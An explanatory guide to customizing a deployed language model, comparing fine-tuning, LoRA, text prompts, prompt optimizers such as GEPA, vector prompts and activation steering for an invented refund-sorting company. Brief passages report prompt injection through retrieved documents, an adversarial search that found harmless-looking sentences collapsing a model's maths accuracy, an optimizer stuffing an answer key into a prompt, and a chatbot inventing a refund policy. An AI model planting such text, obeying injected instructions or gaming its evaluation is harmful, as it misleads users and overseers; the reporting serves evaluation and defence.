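# Changing a Language Model's Weights or Controlling It at Inference Time: How to Customize a Deployed Model

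## What can be changed in a deployed language model, and by whom

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Inference is running the trained model to get answers, and a deployed model is one that answers live requests.

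An organization that deploys a language model usually wants it to do specific tasks, such as sorting refund requests into the organization's own categories or writing replies that follow its returns policy. Parameter-level customization trains the model's existing weights or trains extra weights that are added to the model. Inference-time control leaves the weights unchanged and shapes the model's behavior while it runs, by supplying text or learned vectors or by changing the model's internal state.

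An invented company that handles customer support for online shops will illustrate the choice. It runs one open 8-billion-parameter model on its own servers. The example model here is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights Meta publishes. This shared model is the company's base model, and the company builds tasks on top of it. A task is a job with its own inputs, desired outputs and test set. The company has 50 tasks now and expects to have 500. Each task uses a 2,000-token prompt, and the company replaces the base model with a newer version twice a year.

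### One request, from text to answer

Suppose a shopper writes that order 1182 was charged twice and asks for one payment back. The company's software puts its refund-sorting prompt before the message and sends both to the model. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A learned matrix then supplies one vector, called an embedding, for each token number, according to *Prompt Embedding Inputs* from vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. In Llama 3.1 8B, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the 2,000-token prompt and a 20-token message enter the model as 2,020 embeddings.

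The embeddings then pass through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. The vectors these steps produce are called activations. After the last layer, an output head turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The server uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until it has a complete label such as "duplicate charge".

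Most of the arithmetic inside a layer has the same form, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write as

h′ = Wh + b

Here h is the activation going in and h′ the activation coming out, while the matrix W and the vector b (the bias) are weights. W and b stay the same for every request, and h is different for every request. (Llama's layers happen to have no b, which amounts to setting it to zero.)

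### Four places for task information

The company can train the model to sort each message into one of its six refund categories, which stores the task in the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 8 billion weights. LoRA freezes them and trains a much smaller adapter, consisting of a pair of matrices per layer whose product the server adds to the base weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a training objective that works with either method and makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, relative to a reference model.

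It can put the same information in the text input, as instructions, examples or reference passages. The company currently does this for its 50 tasks.

A request can also supply vectors at the input. The embedding look-up produces only vectors that belong to real tokens, but the layers will process any list of 4,096 numbers, including lists that match no token. A vector prompt, or soft prompt, is a short sequence of such vectors that has been trained for a task. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software, a request that carries vectors skips the tokenizer and the look-up and goes straight to the layers.

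Finally, the company can use activation steering to intervene further up, adding a vector to h at a chosen layer while the model runs. This shifts the model's behavior in the direction the vector represents. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point of a path across it, and steering to deflecting the path partway. To undo steering, the company only has to stop adding the vector.

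These places differ a good deal in how many numbers each task requires. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, several representative vector methods use roughly 100 to 130,000 numbers per task, while a LoRA adapter uses more than 3 million. One vector prompt in the comparison has 81,920 numbers, the size of twenty embeddings.

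This list leaves out the output, which *AI Steerability 360*, an IBM toolkit (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), treats as a separate control surface alongside the input, the weights and the activations. A server can adjust the scores before it picks a token, or allow only tokens that continue one of the six permitted labels. This restriction guarantees a valid label but does little to make it correct, so the company would normally combine it with one of the other methods.

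### Who can reach each place

| Where the task information goes | What the company stores for one task | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A LoRA adapter, or a full copy of the model | A hosted training service |
| Text input | A text prompt | A text-only API |
| Vectors at the input | A few dozen vectors | An endpoint that accepts vectors |
| Activations | One or more vectors, with a layer and a strength for each | The running model's internals |

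An API lets one program send requests to another. Most commercial model APIs accept text, and often images, and return text. This is why prompting works even on closed models such as GPT-6, as Park and colleagues point out.

With most hosted training services, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. Some of these services cover closed models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as well as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The provider can also withdraw access, as OpenAI is doing for new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* instead runs a training loop that the customer writes. It trains LoRA adapters for open-weight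 models only, and the customer can download the result and serve it elsewhere.

Users can input vectors only through an endpoint that accepts them, and few commercial endpoints do. The operator of a self-hosted vLLM server can enable vector input with a single flag, but the documentation advises doing so only for trusted users because input of the wrong shape may crash the engine. Producing a good vector prompt is harder than getting a server to accept one. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how to change each number in the prompt to reduce the error. This requires running calculations backwards through the model's weights. Search methods that use only the model's outputs generally perform worse.

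Activations are the hardest part of a model to access from outside. The blogger Goedecke notes that people who use a model through an API cannot steer its activations. For a model like GPT-5.5, for example, only OpenAI could find or expose steering vectors.

The support company holds the weights and runs the server, so it can make changes in all four places. A competitor that rents a closed model may be able to change only the text prompt, in which case much of the comparison between approaches would not apply to it.

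### The argument for keeping tasks out of the weights

*Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Salesforce AI Research, argues that access to the input matters more than access to the weights. It distinguishes parameter-level customization, which changes the weights, from interface-level control, which changes the input to a fixed model.

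Yang and colleagues' objection to fine-tuning is economic. Each trained task needs a training run, an evaluation and a redeployment. A company can spread those costs over a long period if the task is valuable and changes little, so LoRA and preference optimization suit "a small number of stable, high-value tasks". Yang and colleagues argue that real deployments have many tasks, which keep changing as data, users' demands and products change. Each change requires another cycle of training and deployment, and somebody has to track which version serves which task. They expect these burdens to "scale poorly as the number of supported tasks grows". With interface-level control, all users share one model, and only the small input that accompanies each request differs. Yang and colleagues still see a role for fine-tuning in coarse or infrequent changes, such as moving a model to a new domain.

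Yang and colleagues argue this but do not measure it. Their experiments compare text prompts with vector prompts as the amount of labeled data grows, using one model, LLaMA3-8B Instruct, and one task, SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of a sentence on a five-step scale. The experiments do not include LoRA adapters, and results from a single task cannot show what happens with 500 tasks. Yang and colleagues also do not count engineers' hours, training runs or failed deployments.

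The claim seems most plausible for merged adapters, where each task needs its own full copy of the base model. It is less obvious for adapters that stay separate, because a single base model can serve every task in that case too. Prompts also need version control and testing. If the base model is updated twice a year, the support company has to run 100 task checks a year for 50 tasks and 1,000 for 500, whichever approach it takes. The approaches may differ in how much work follows when a task fails its check.

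### Cases that fit neither side well

An unmerged LoRA adapter resembles a prompt in some ways. The base weights stay frozen, the server can apply the adapter to one request and omit it from the next, and deleting the adapter file removes the customization. But the adapter is a set of trained weights that changes a layer's effective weight matrix W, so it belongs with parameter-level customization.

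In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a layer with adapter matrices B and A and strength m computes (W + mBA)h + b, while a layer with a steering vector v computes Wh + b + mv. The adapter's term, mBAh, depends on h and therefore on what the shopper wrote, whereas the steering vector adds the same mv for every message. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (the inner dimension of B and A) stores 65,536 numbers, and a steering vector stores 4,096.

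But mv is also a change to the bias b, as Xu and colleagues note, and biases are weights. Park and colleagues classify BitFit, which trains only a model's biases, as weight-based and put steering vectors in a separate category, although both can add a constant vector to the same sum. In that case, the classification depends only on whether the vector is saved as part of the model or supplied at run time.

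Prompt tuning, the standard way to learn a vector prompt, is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues' table of methods lists it under parameter-level customization, with LoRA and DPO, but also marks it as involving no parameter update. Their thesis, however, is that vector prompts are the alternative to parameter-level customization. The table probably groups methods by what it takes to produce them, and prompt tuning needs gradients, while the thesis concerns what the deployed model receives. Elsewhere in the paper, they insist on keeping those two questions separate. Ostermann and colleagues also group soft prompts with LoRA under "parameter-efficient fine-tuning" while acknowledging that the weights do not change. For someone operating a deployed model, what happens at run time seems the better criterion. By that criterion, a vector prompt is inference-time control, even though making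 it requires a training run.

Park and colleagues consistently classify methods by where the task information resides, which gives them three groups, namely weights, prompts (meaning text) and embeddings. They define weights as the parameters of a transformation and activations as what the transformation produces. Vector prompts and steering vectors are both activations, so both count as embeddings. The grouping reflects a real similarity between them, and Park and colleagues complain that papers on newer kinds of learned vectors rarely compare them with soft prompts.

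Grouping embedding methods with activation methods works less well for questions of access. Park and colleagues say that embedding methods require access to internal activations, but a vLLM client can send vectors at the input without accessing the model's layers. It therefore helps to distinguish access to input embeddings from access to internal activations.

Even a text prompt has some claim to being a change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) contains a proof that context acts on a transformer block like a low-rank update of its weights, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves an exact equivalence for a block modeled on Google's Gemma. The core of the construction fits in a few lines. Let a be the output of the attention step at some token when the instruction is absent, and a + δ the output when it is present. The next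 matrix W turns these into Wa and Wa + Wδ. Now remove the instruction and replace W with

W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Applied to a, this new matrix gives Wa + Wδ, exactly what the instruction would have produced. (A matching adjustment to a bias completes the equivalence.)

The patch differs from token to token because a and δ do. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes these patches as impractical for durable storage and replaces them with a single patch fitted to many examples, which only approximates the prompt's effect. The company therefore cannot simply save its 2,000-token prompt as a weight change.

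### Specification, test set and pass mark

These distinctions don't determine which approach will sort refund requests best. To find out, the company has to define what counts as a correct answer, and that work is the same whether it uses a prompt or an adapter.

Customization starts with a written specification. For refund sorting, the specification might define the input as one customer message in English and the output as exactly one of six labels. It might also include rules that a message with two complaints gets the label of the complaint involving the larger sum, and that a message with no refund request gets "other". People who label messages by hand tend to discover missing rules quickly, so the first draft usually has to be revised within the first fifty messages.

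The next step is to set aside a held-out test set of real messages with correct labels, which nobody uses to write the prompt, choose its examples or train an adapter. If the same messages are used for both building and testing, the score overstates the performance of whichever method fitted them most closely. Yang and colleagues urge practitioners to assemble task-specific training and evaluation data instead of endlessly editing prompts by hand. Their advice is about vector prompts, but it applies equally to LoRA.

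Miehling and colleagues build the same idea into their toolkit, where a "use case" pairs held-out data with one or more metrics and a "benchmark" compares methods on it, running each item several times if the output varies. One of their examples shows why more than one metric is useful, since measuring only instruction-following would have missed a loss of answer quality. They applied a method that increases a model's attention to the instructions in a prompt to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Up to a point, stronger steering made the model follow instructions better while the general quality of its answers fell. Past that point, both got worse.

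The company should set the pass mark before anyone builds anything. If the mark is 95% correct, a method that is truly right 95% of the time will usually score within about 2 percentage points of it on 400 test messages, and within about 4 on 100. A one-point gap between a prompt and an adapter therefore means very little at either size. Some errors do more harm than others, so the company may want a stricter mark for messages that report fraud. If those make up 2% of the traffic, a random sample of 400 will contain only about eight, and the company will have to collect more of them deliberately.

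At 400 messages a task, 50 tasks need 20,000 labels and 500 tasks need 200,000. The company will probably have to accept smaller test sets, and wider margins of error, for tasks where mistakes do little harm.

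## Controlling a fixed model with text

Once the company has a specification and a test set for refund sorting, it can start by writing the task into the model's input, which requires no training or special access. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works because changing the prompt changes the activations that the same weights operate on. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, traces the method's popularity to an early finding that it could approach the accuracy of fine-tuning without any training.

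### What goes into the prompt

The company would usually begin with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the customer's message. The chat format keeps the two separate. Models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are trained on conversations in which good answers follow the system prompt, so one plain sentence there can have a large effect. For refund sorting, the company would use it to define the six labels, give the rule for messages with two complaints, and ask the model to reply with only the label.

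Worked examples come next, each pairing a message with its correct label. They help with distinctions that are hard to put into words. Language models learn in pretraining to continue patterns, so after several labeled messages, a model is likely to produce another label, and it tends to give a new message the label of similar examples. Examples near the boundary between two labels therefore usually help more than easy ones.

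Some tasks need facts that the weights don't contain, such as this month's returns policy. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to each message and pastes them into the prompt, so the model can copy details such as a deadline or a fee. Without those passages, the model may invent the details. Dingler cites Air Canada, whose support chatbot made up a refund policy that a tribunal then held the airline to. RAG can fail in the search or in the answer, so *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends testing the two separately and including questions that the documents cannot answer. Pasted text also allows prompt injection, in which a document contains an attacker's instructions.

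A prompt can also describe tools, which are functions such as "look up order", each with a name, a purpose and a list of arguments. The model writes a call as text, and the company's software executes it. Other programs have to parse these calls, so it is risky to rely on instructions alone for the format. The server can enforce the format with constrained decoding, which allows only valid tokens, as it can for the six refund labels. According to Dingler, constrained decoding can make the model's reasoning worse, and some developers prefer to let the model write freely and repair the output afterwards. For refund sorting, the company could let the model reason for a sentence or two and constrain only the final label.

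An assistant that handles many kinds of request cannot keep every task's instructions in its prompt all the time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other resources for an agent (a model acting through tools over several steps). Under the open Agent Skills standard, which Anthropic published in December 2025, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill and loads the rest when needed. If the company's descriptions took 50 tokens each, 50 tasks would need 2,500 tokens up front instead of 100,000 for all the full prompts. Refund sorting on its own doesn't need skills, because the server is already set up to attach the right prompt.

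Skills seem to help when people write them well and keep them short. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks, curated skills raised scores by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 across 18 configurations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports earlier figures from the same benchmark, in which moderately detailed skills raised scores by 18.8 points, exhaustive ones lowered them by 2.9, and skills that models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit becomes less reliable when agents must search among 34,000 real skills. A library of 500 is much smaller, but the right skill may still be hard to find if support tasks have very similar descriptions.

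### Automating the revisions with GEPA

Improving a prompt by hand means reading the errors, guessing at their cause and editing the text. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA*, automate that work. Their program, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, needs a starting prompt, a training set, a validation set, and a scoring function that can explain its scores in words. It then repeats four steps:

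1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates and run the task with it on a few training examples.
2. Give a language model the full record of those runs, including the reasoning, the outputs and the feedback, and have it diagnose in words what went wrong.
3. Have that model write a revised prompt based on the diagnosis.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same examples. If the score rises, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

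When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The "Pareto" part is how GEPA chooses which prompt to build on in step 1. Suppose one refund prompt gets 80 of 100 validation messages right, while another gets only 70 but is the only one to handle messages with two complaints. A search that always builds on the best prompt would lose what the second one does well. GEPA keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one example, except those that another candidate matches or beats on every example. It then samples from the remaining candidates, favoring those with the top score on more examples. In an experiment on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues found that this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best candidate.

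The main comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, which is about the size of the support company's model. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter and used 24,000 runs on each task.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs GEPA used |
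|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
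| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, by 6 points on average and by up to 19. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 problems and the gap was about two of them. Training all the weights with GRPO, instead of only an adapter, gave similar results.

The headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run of the task) compares GRPO's whole budget with the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best IFBench prompt. Measured by whole budgets, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer runs. GEPA also received written feedback on each run, while GRPO received only a number. This is a real advantage of working in text, but it depends on having a scoring function that produces written explanations. The result also concerns small budgets, and Yang and colleagues found that optimized text stops improving as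 labeled data grows.

GEPA also works on closed models. It raised the six-task average on GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts it optimized for Qwen3 8B reached 62.0 on GPT-4.1 Mini without changes.

Later tests by other groups have had more mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had found their largest gain, neither model improved. For Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line starting prompt unchanged. The two HotpotQA setups differ, but the most likely explanation is that the newer models already did what the older one needed a better prompt to do.

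Giummarra and colleagues also explain why an optimizer's own scores tend to flatter it. If it tries k candidates on n validation examples and keeps the best, luck alone produces an apparent gain of roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the score difference between a candidate and the starting prompt. With 100 examples, nine candidates and σ = 0.181, that comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's validation gain in that case was 1.3 points, and it vanished on new questions. The formula is only a rough guide. SkillOpt, a related program that edits a skill file, once gained 15.6 points on its selection set and then lost 3.2 on unseen questions.

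An optimizer can also copy training answers into the prompt. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied GEPA to a GPT-5.4 agent that writes reports with citations. The agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.20 on the 24 validation tasks but by only 0.08 on 500 held-out tasks on new topics. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were an answer key to the training questions, which did not raise the score even on those questions. When the optimizer received a single number instead of itemized feedback, its prompts did worse than the original on new topics. A short hand-written version of the rules GEPA found reproduced most of the gain. Because an optimized prompt is readable, the company can likewise keep the rules and delete the rest.

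### Searching for shorter prompts

When a program optimizes a prompt for accuracy, the prompt tends to get longer. The two prompts in Lumer and colleagues' agent grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded a prompt for checking tool calls from 358 tokens to 1,599, with gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures. The model must process the extra text on every request, although prompt caching reduces the computation.

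*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt length as a second objective alongside accuracy. It looks for a set of prompts in which none is both shorter and more accurate than another, and leaves the choice among them to the user. Combining accuracy and length into a single weighted score would mean deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter prompt before knowing what trade-offs are possible.

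In each of eight rounds, a refiner rewrites the current prompts to correct errors, and a condenser deletes or merges parts to remove 10–20% of the tokens. Scoring every new prompt would take a lot of computation, so CRAFT estimates each prompt's score optimistically by adding an allowance for uncertainty to its average score so far. It then tests the eight prompts that appear closest to the best available trade-offs between length and accuracy, and keeps four that range from short to accurate.

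Across six classification and reasoning benchmarks, with GPT-5 running the prompts, CRAFT ranked best overall on a combination of accuracy, prompt length and variety of trade-offs. On BeaverTails, a test of classifying harmful content, its best score was 63.0 and its shortest acceptable prompt had 512 tokens. Without the condenser, the best score was the same, but the shortest acceptable prompt grew to 1,013 tokens. The results were less favorable on GoEmotions, a test of identifying the emotions in a comment, where the condenser cut the shortest acceptable prompt from 2,130 tokens to 563 but lowered the best score from 41.0 to 37.0. These comparisons come from single runs.

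CRAFT is designed for short classification tasks such as refund sorting, and a 2,000-token prompt probably contains text that can be cut. But Kumar and colleagues tested CRAFT's prompts only on OpenAI models. A small model such as Llama 3.1 8B may need explanations that GPT-5 can do without.

### Adapting the software around an agent

If the company builds an agent that issues refunds as well as sorting requests, the results will also depend on the agent's harness. This is the software that shows the model its situation, offers it tools, executes its calls and returns the results. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, leave the weights alone and improve the harness with a system called LIFE-HARNESS, which intervenes at four points:

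- Before a task starts, it adds clarifications to the tool descriptions, for instance that the agent must look up an order before refunding it.
- It retrieves short procedures that worked on similar tasks and puts them in the system prompt.
- When the model issues a call, program code checks it against the tool's rules and blocks calls that are certain to fail, with a message explaining why.
- After each step, code looks for repeated actions or stalled progress and tells the model to change course.

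The model may not follow the tool descriptions and procedures, which are prompt text, but the checks on calls are ordinary code and apply whatever the model does.

Xu, Wen and Li built a harness by having GPT-5.5 study a small model's failed runs on training tasks and propose changes. The small model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They kept a change only if it raised accuracy on the same batch of training tasks. After six rounds, they froze the harness and tested it on new tasks. Average accuracy rose from 27.9% to 59.5% on four environments from AgentBench, which include online shopping and database queries. It rose from 36.3% to 71.0% on three simulated customer-service desks, for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The harness also beat prompt-only optimization in all seven environments.

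Different parts mattered in different environments. Removing the checks on calls cut accuracy on the airline desk by 62% in relative terms, but by only 1% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In ALFWorld, removing the detection of stalled progress cut accuracy by 87%.

The gains carried over to other models. Xu, Wen and Li reused the same harnesses on 17 other open models and added an eighth environment. Across all 18 models, accuracy rose in 132 of 144 combinations of model and environment. Average gains were smaller on frontier models, at 2.8 points for GPT 5.5, 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4 for Opus 4.8, probably because these models make fewer of the mistakes that a harness can catch. On customer-service tasks, Qwen2.5-32B with the harness scored 7.5 points higher than a version trained for tool use, and adding the harness also improved that version.

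All of these environments have fixed rules that code can check. An agent that issues refunds fits that description fairly well, but refund sorting does not, because it produces a single label and so has no sequence of actions to correct.

### How text control fails

Park and colleagues list sensitivity to how the prompt is written among the main weaknesses of prompting. Accuracy can vary substantially with the phrasing of the instructions and the choice and order of the examples. The company can measure this by paraphrasing the instructions, shuffling the examples and scoring each variant. If the scores vary more than sampling error would explain, the prompt is fragile and its original score was partly due to luck.

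In an extreme case, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that lower a score. Sentences about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder copied from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Format errors are worth counting separately, because a test that records only right and wrong would make this look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

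Long prompts can dilute instructions. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can draw on, so added text competes with the rule that applies to a particular message. The losses from exhaustive skill files are consistent with this, as is a result from Lumer and colleagues' main run, where the two longest candidates scored below a shorter one. That result is weak evidence because it rests on only 24 validation tasks. In a test set, dilution tends to appear as a cluster of errors on one rule. If the model applies that rule correctly when the prompt contains little else, the prompt's length is the likely cause.

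Adding sensible general advice to a prompt can lower a model's scores. Commey added to task prompts for two small models the kind of generic rules and instructions that people often regard as improvements. Each model was then tested on three suites of 30 cases each. One suite asked for data in strict JSON (a structured text format), one asked for cited answers from supplied documents, and one asked the model to follow various precise instructions. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check.

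| Suite and model | Original prompt | Generic rules added to the user prompt | Full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction, Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| JSON extraction, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Cited answers, Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Cited answers, Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Precise instructions, Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Precise instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 17 | 19 |

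With 30 cases, a difference of three or four could be chance, but the drop from 26 to 9 is far too large for that. The system prompt that repaired JSON extraction also reduced Qwen's cited answers by ten. The extraction gains are less impressive than they look, because many of the failures under the original prompts were only JSON wrapped in formatting marks or explanations. Constrained decoding would have prevented much of that without changing the prompt. Commey's cases are synthetic, and the checks look for citation marks and expected terms but don't test whether the source supports the answer.

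A prompt edit is therefore a change to production software, and Dingler argues that teams should keep prompts under version control and test each edit before release. In May 2025, a single unreviewed edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. An update to the base model can also break a prompt that nobody has edited. Dingler thinks teams skip these tests because, unlike most software tests, they cost money on every run. Scoring one 2,000-token prompt on 400 messages requires processing about 800,000 tokens.

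### Two revisions of the refund-sorting prompt

The company has 400 test messages for refund sorting and a pass mark of 95%. It has also labeled 200 development messages. Staff read the errors only in the development set and use the test set only for scores. (The scores here are as invented as the company.)

In the first version of the prompt, label definitions and extracts from the returns policy take up most of the 2,000 tokens. The prompt ends with the instruction "Choose the one label that fits this message", and the server restricts the output to the six labels. This version labels 332 of the 400 test messages correctly, or 83%. Most errors on the development set are of two kinds. When a message contains two complaints, the model chooses the label for the first one. It also gives refund labels to questions such as "Where is my parcel?", even though the customer hasn't asked for a refund.

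The specification covers both cases, but the prompt doesn't. The first revision adds two rules: "If there are two complaints, label the one involving the larger sum. If the customer does not request a refund, answer 'other'." The score rises to 364, or 91%. The revised prompt corrects 44 messages but mislabels 12 that the previous version got right. The development set suggests that the second rule caused these new errors, because messages like "You charged me twice, please sort this out" never mention a refund and now get "other". *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that revising a prompt only from its failures can break cases it used to solve.

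The second revision therefore draws on successes as well. It adds that reporting a wrong charge counts as requesting a refund, and it includes four new worked examples from the development set, two that the previous version got wrong and two that both versions got right. To make room, staff cut a passage on shipping rates that no label depends on. The new version gets 382 messages right, or 95.5%, with 24 newly right and 6 newly wrong.

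That passes, but by less than the margin of error for 400 messages. When staff put the four examples in five other orders, the scores range from 94.5% to 96%. The company has also used the same test set to compare several versions, so it should score the chosen version once on fresh labeled messages before relying on it.

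## Controlling a fixed model with vectors

The refund-sorting prompt narrowly passes its test and takes up about 2,000 tokens of every request. If the company labeled another thousand messages, staff would struggle to use them to improve the prompt's wording. With a vector prompt, a training program can use those labels directly to set the vectors' numbers.

### Training a vector prompt

Suppose the company chooses a prompt of 32 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers to match Llama's embeddings. The training program can start with the embeddings of 32 ordinary words. It puts these vectors before the embeddings of a labeled message, runs the model, and records the probability the model assigns to the correct label. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the vectors, but not the model's weights, to raise this probability, and repeats with more messages.

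In symbols, it looks for the prompt P that maximizes

Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the customer's message, yₜ is the t-th token of the correct label, and the sum covers every label token in the training set. Full fine-tuning maximizes the same sum by changing the weights, which are fixed here.

The trained vectors contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or about 262 KB at 16 bits each. They take up 32 positions in the input, and the company might also keep a short text instruction that lists the six labels. Staff cannot read the vectors as they could a text prompt, so if the model mishandles messages with two complaints, they cannot find the faulty rule and edit it. They have to change the training data and train again. They also have to retrain or convert the vectors when the base model changes.

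Learned vectors are sensitive to their starting values and training settings, according to Park and colleagues, and recent methods often need thousands or tens of thousands of training steps.

### Adding vectors at every layer

Prompt tuning supplies vectors only at the input, but Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained vectors for every layer. When a model reads a token, each attention step computes a key, which determines how much attention the token attracts, and a value, the content the token passes on. The server stores both in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to read the token again. A prefix is a set of trained keys and values that the server puts straight into this cache, as if the model had already read some text. For Llama 3.1 8B, a prefix of 32 positions has about 2.1 million numbers, 16 times as many as the vector prompt.

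The extra numbers helped in Li and Liang's main experiment, in which GPT-2 Medium turned tables of restaurant facts into sentences. Li and Liang scored the sentences with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Prefix at every layer | 69.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.2 |
| 20 vectors at the input only | 61.9 |
| 10 vectors at the input only | 62.2 |
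| 1 vector at the input only | 48.1 |

With 50 to 500 training examples, prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU points, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. It did worse than fine-tuning at summarizing news articles with another model, BART, scoring 36.05 against 37.25 on a similar overlap measure. On small training sets, prefixes that started as the activations of real words did much better than those that started as random values, even when the words were irrelevant to the task, such as "elephant".

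GPT-2 Medium has only 345 million weights, so the weak results for input-only vectors may not apply to an 8-billion-parameter model. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that input-only vectors can match full fine-tuning when the model is large.

### Finding vectors without gradients

Sun and colleagues' own method is for customers who can send vectors to a model but cannot run gradients through it. Their prompt for RoBERTa-large, a model with 1,024-number embeddings, has 50 vectors and therefore 51,200 numbers. That is far too many for trial and error, so they search over a list z of only 500 numbers and compute the prompt as

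P = P₀ + Az

where P₀ is a starting prompt made from random words and A is a fixed random matrix that spreads the 500 numbers across the whole prompt. An evolutionary search program proposes 20 versions of z, has the model run each one, and shifts its next proposals toward the versions that made the correct labels more probable. The budget is 8,000 calls, and each call runs the whole training set. With 16 refund messages for each of six labels, that would mean running the model on 768,000 messages.

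Sun and colleagues tested the method on seven language-understanding tasks, with 16 training examples per class. Black-box tuning averaged 73.0, compared with 63.5 for prompt tuning with gradients, 62.6 for a hand-written prompt and 78.9 for full fine-tuning. They suspect that gradient descent overfitted the small training sets.

The abstract also reports that black-box tuning beat full fine-tuning, but that result depends on a pretrained prompt. For the three tasks that compare two sentences, black-box tuning started from a prompt already trained on MNLI, a large public dataset of sentence pairs, which raised its average across all seven tasks to 83.9. The fine-tuned models had no comparable preparation.

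The method also needs an API that accepts vectors and returns probabilities. The search program did significantly worse when its only feedback was whether each answer was right or wrong. The support company can compute gradients on its own server, so it has little reason to search this way.

### Text and vectors as labeled data grows

Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on SST-5, a five-level sentiment task, using a fixed Llama 3 8B Instruct model and increasing amounts of labeled data. The human-written text prompt had limited accuracy, which barely changed with more data. They produced the second prompt with TextGrad, a program in which a language model criticizes answers and rewrites the prompt in response. That prompt's accuracy rose with the first small batches of data and then leveled off. The third, a vector prompt trained by gradient descent, kept improving across the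 whole range.

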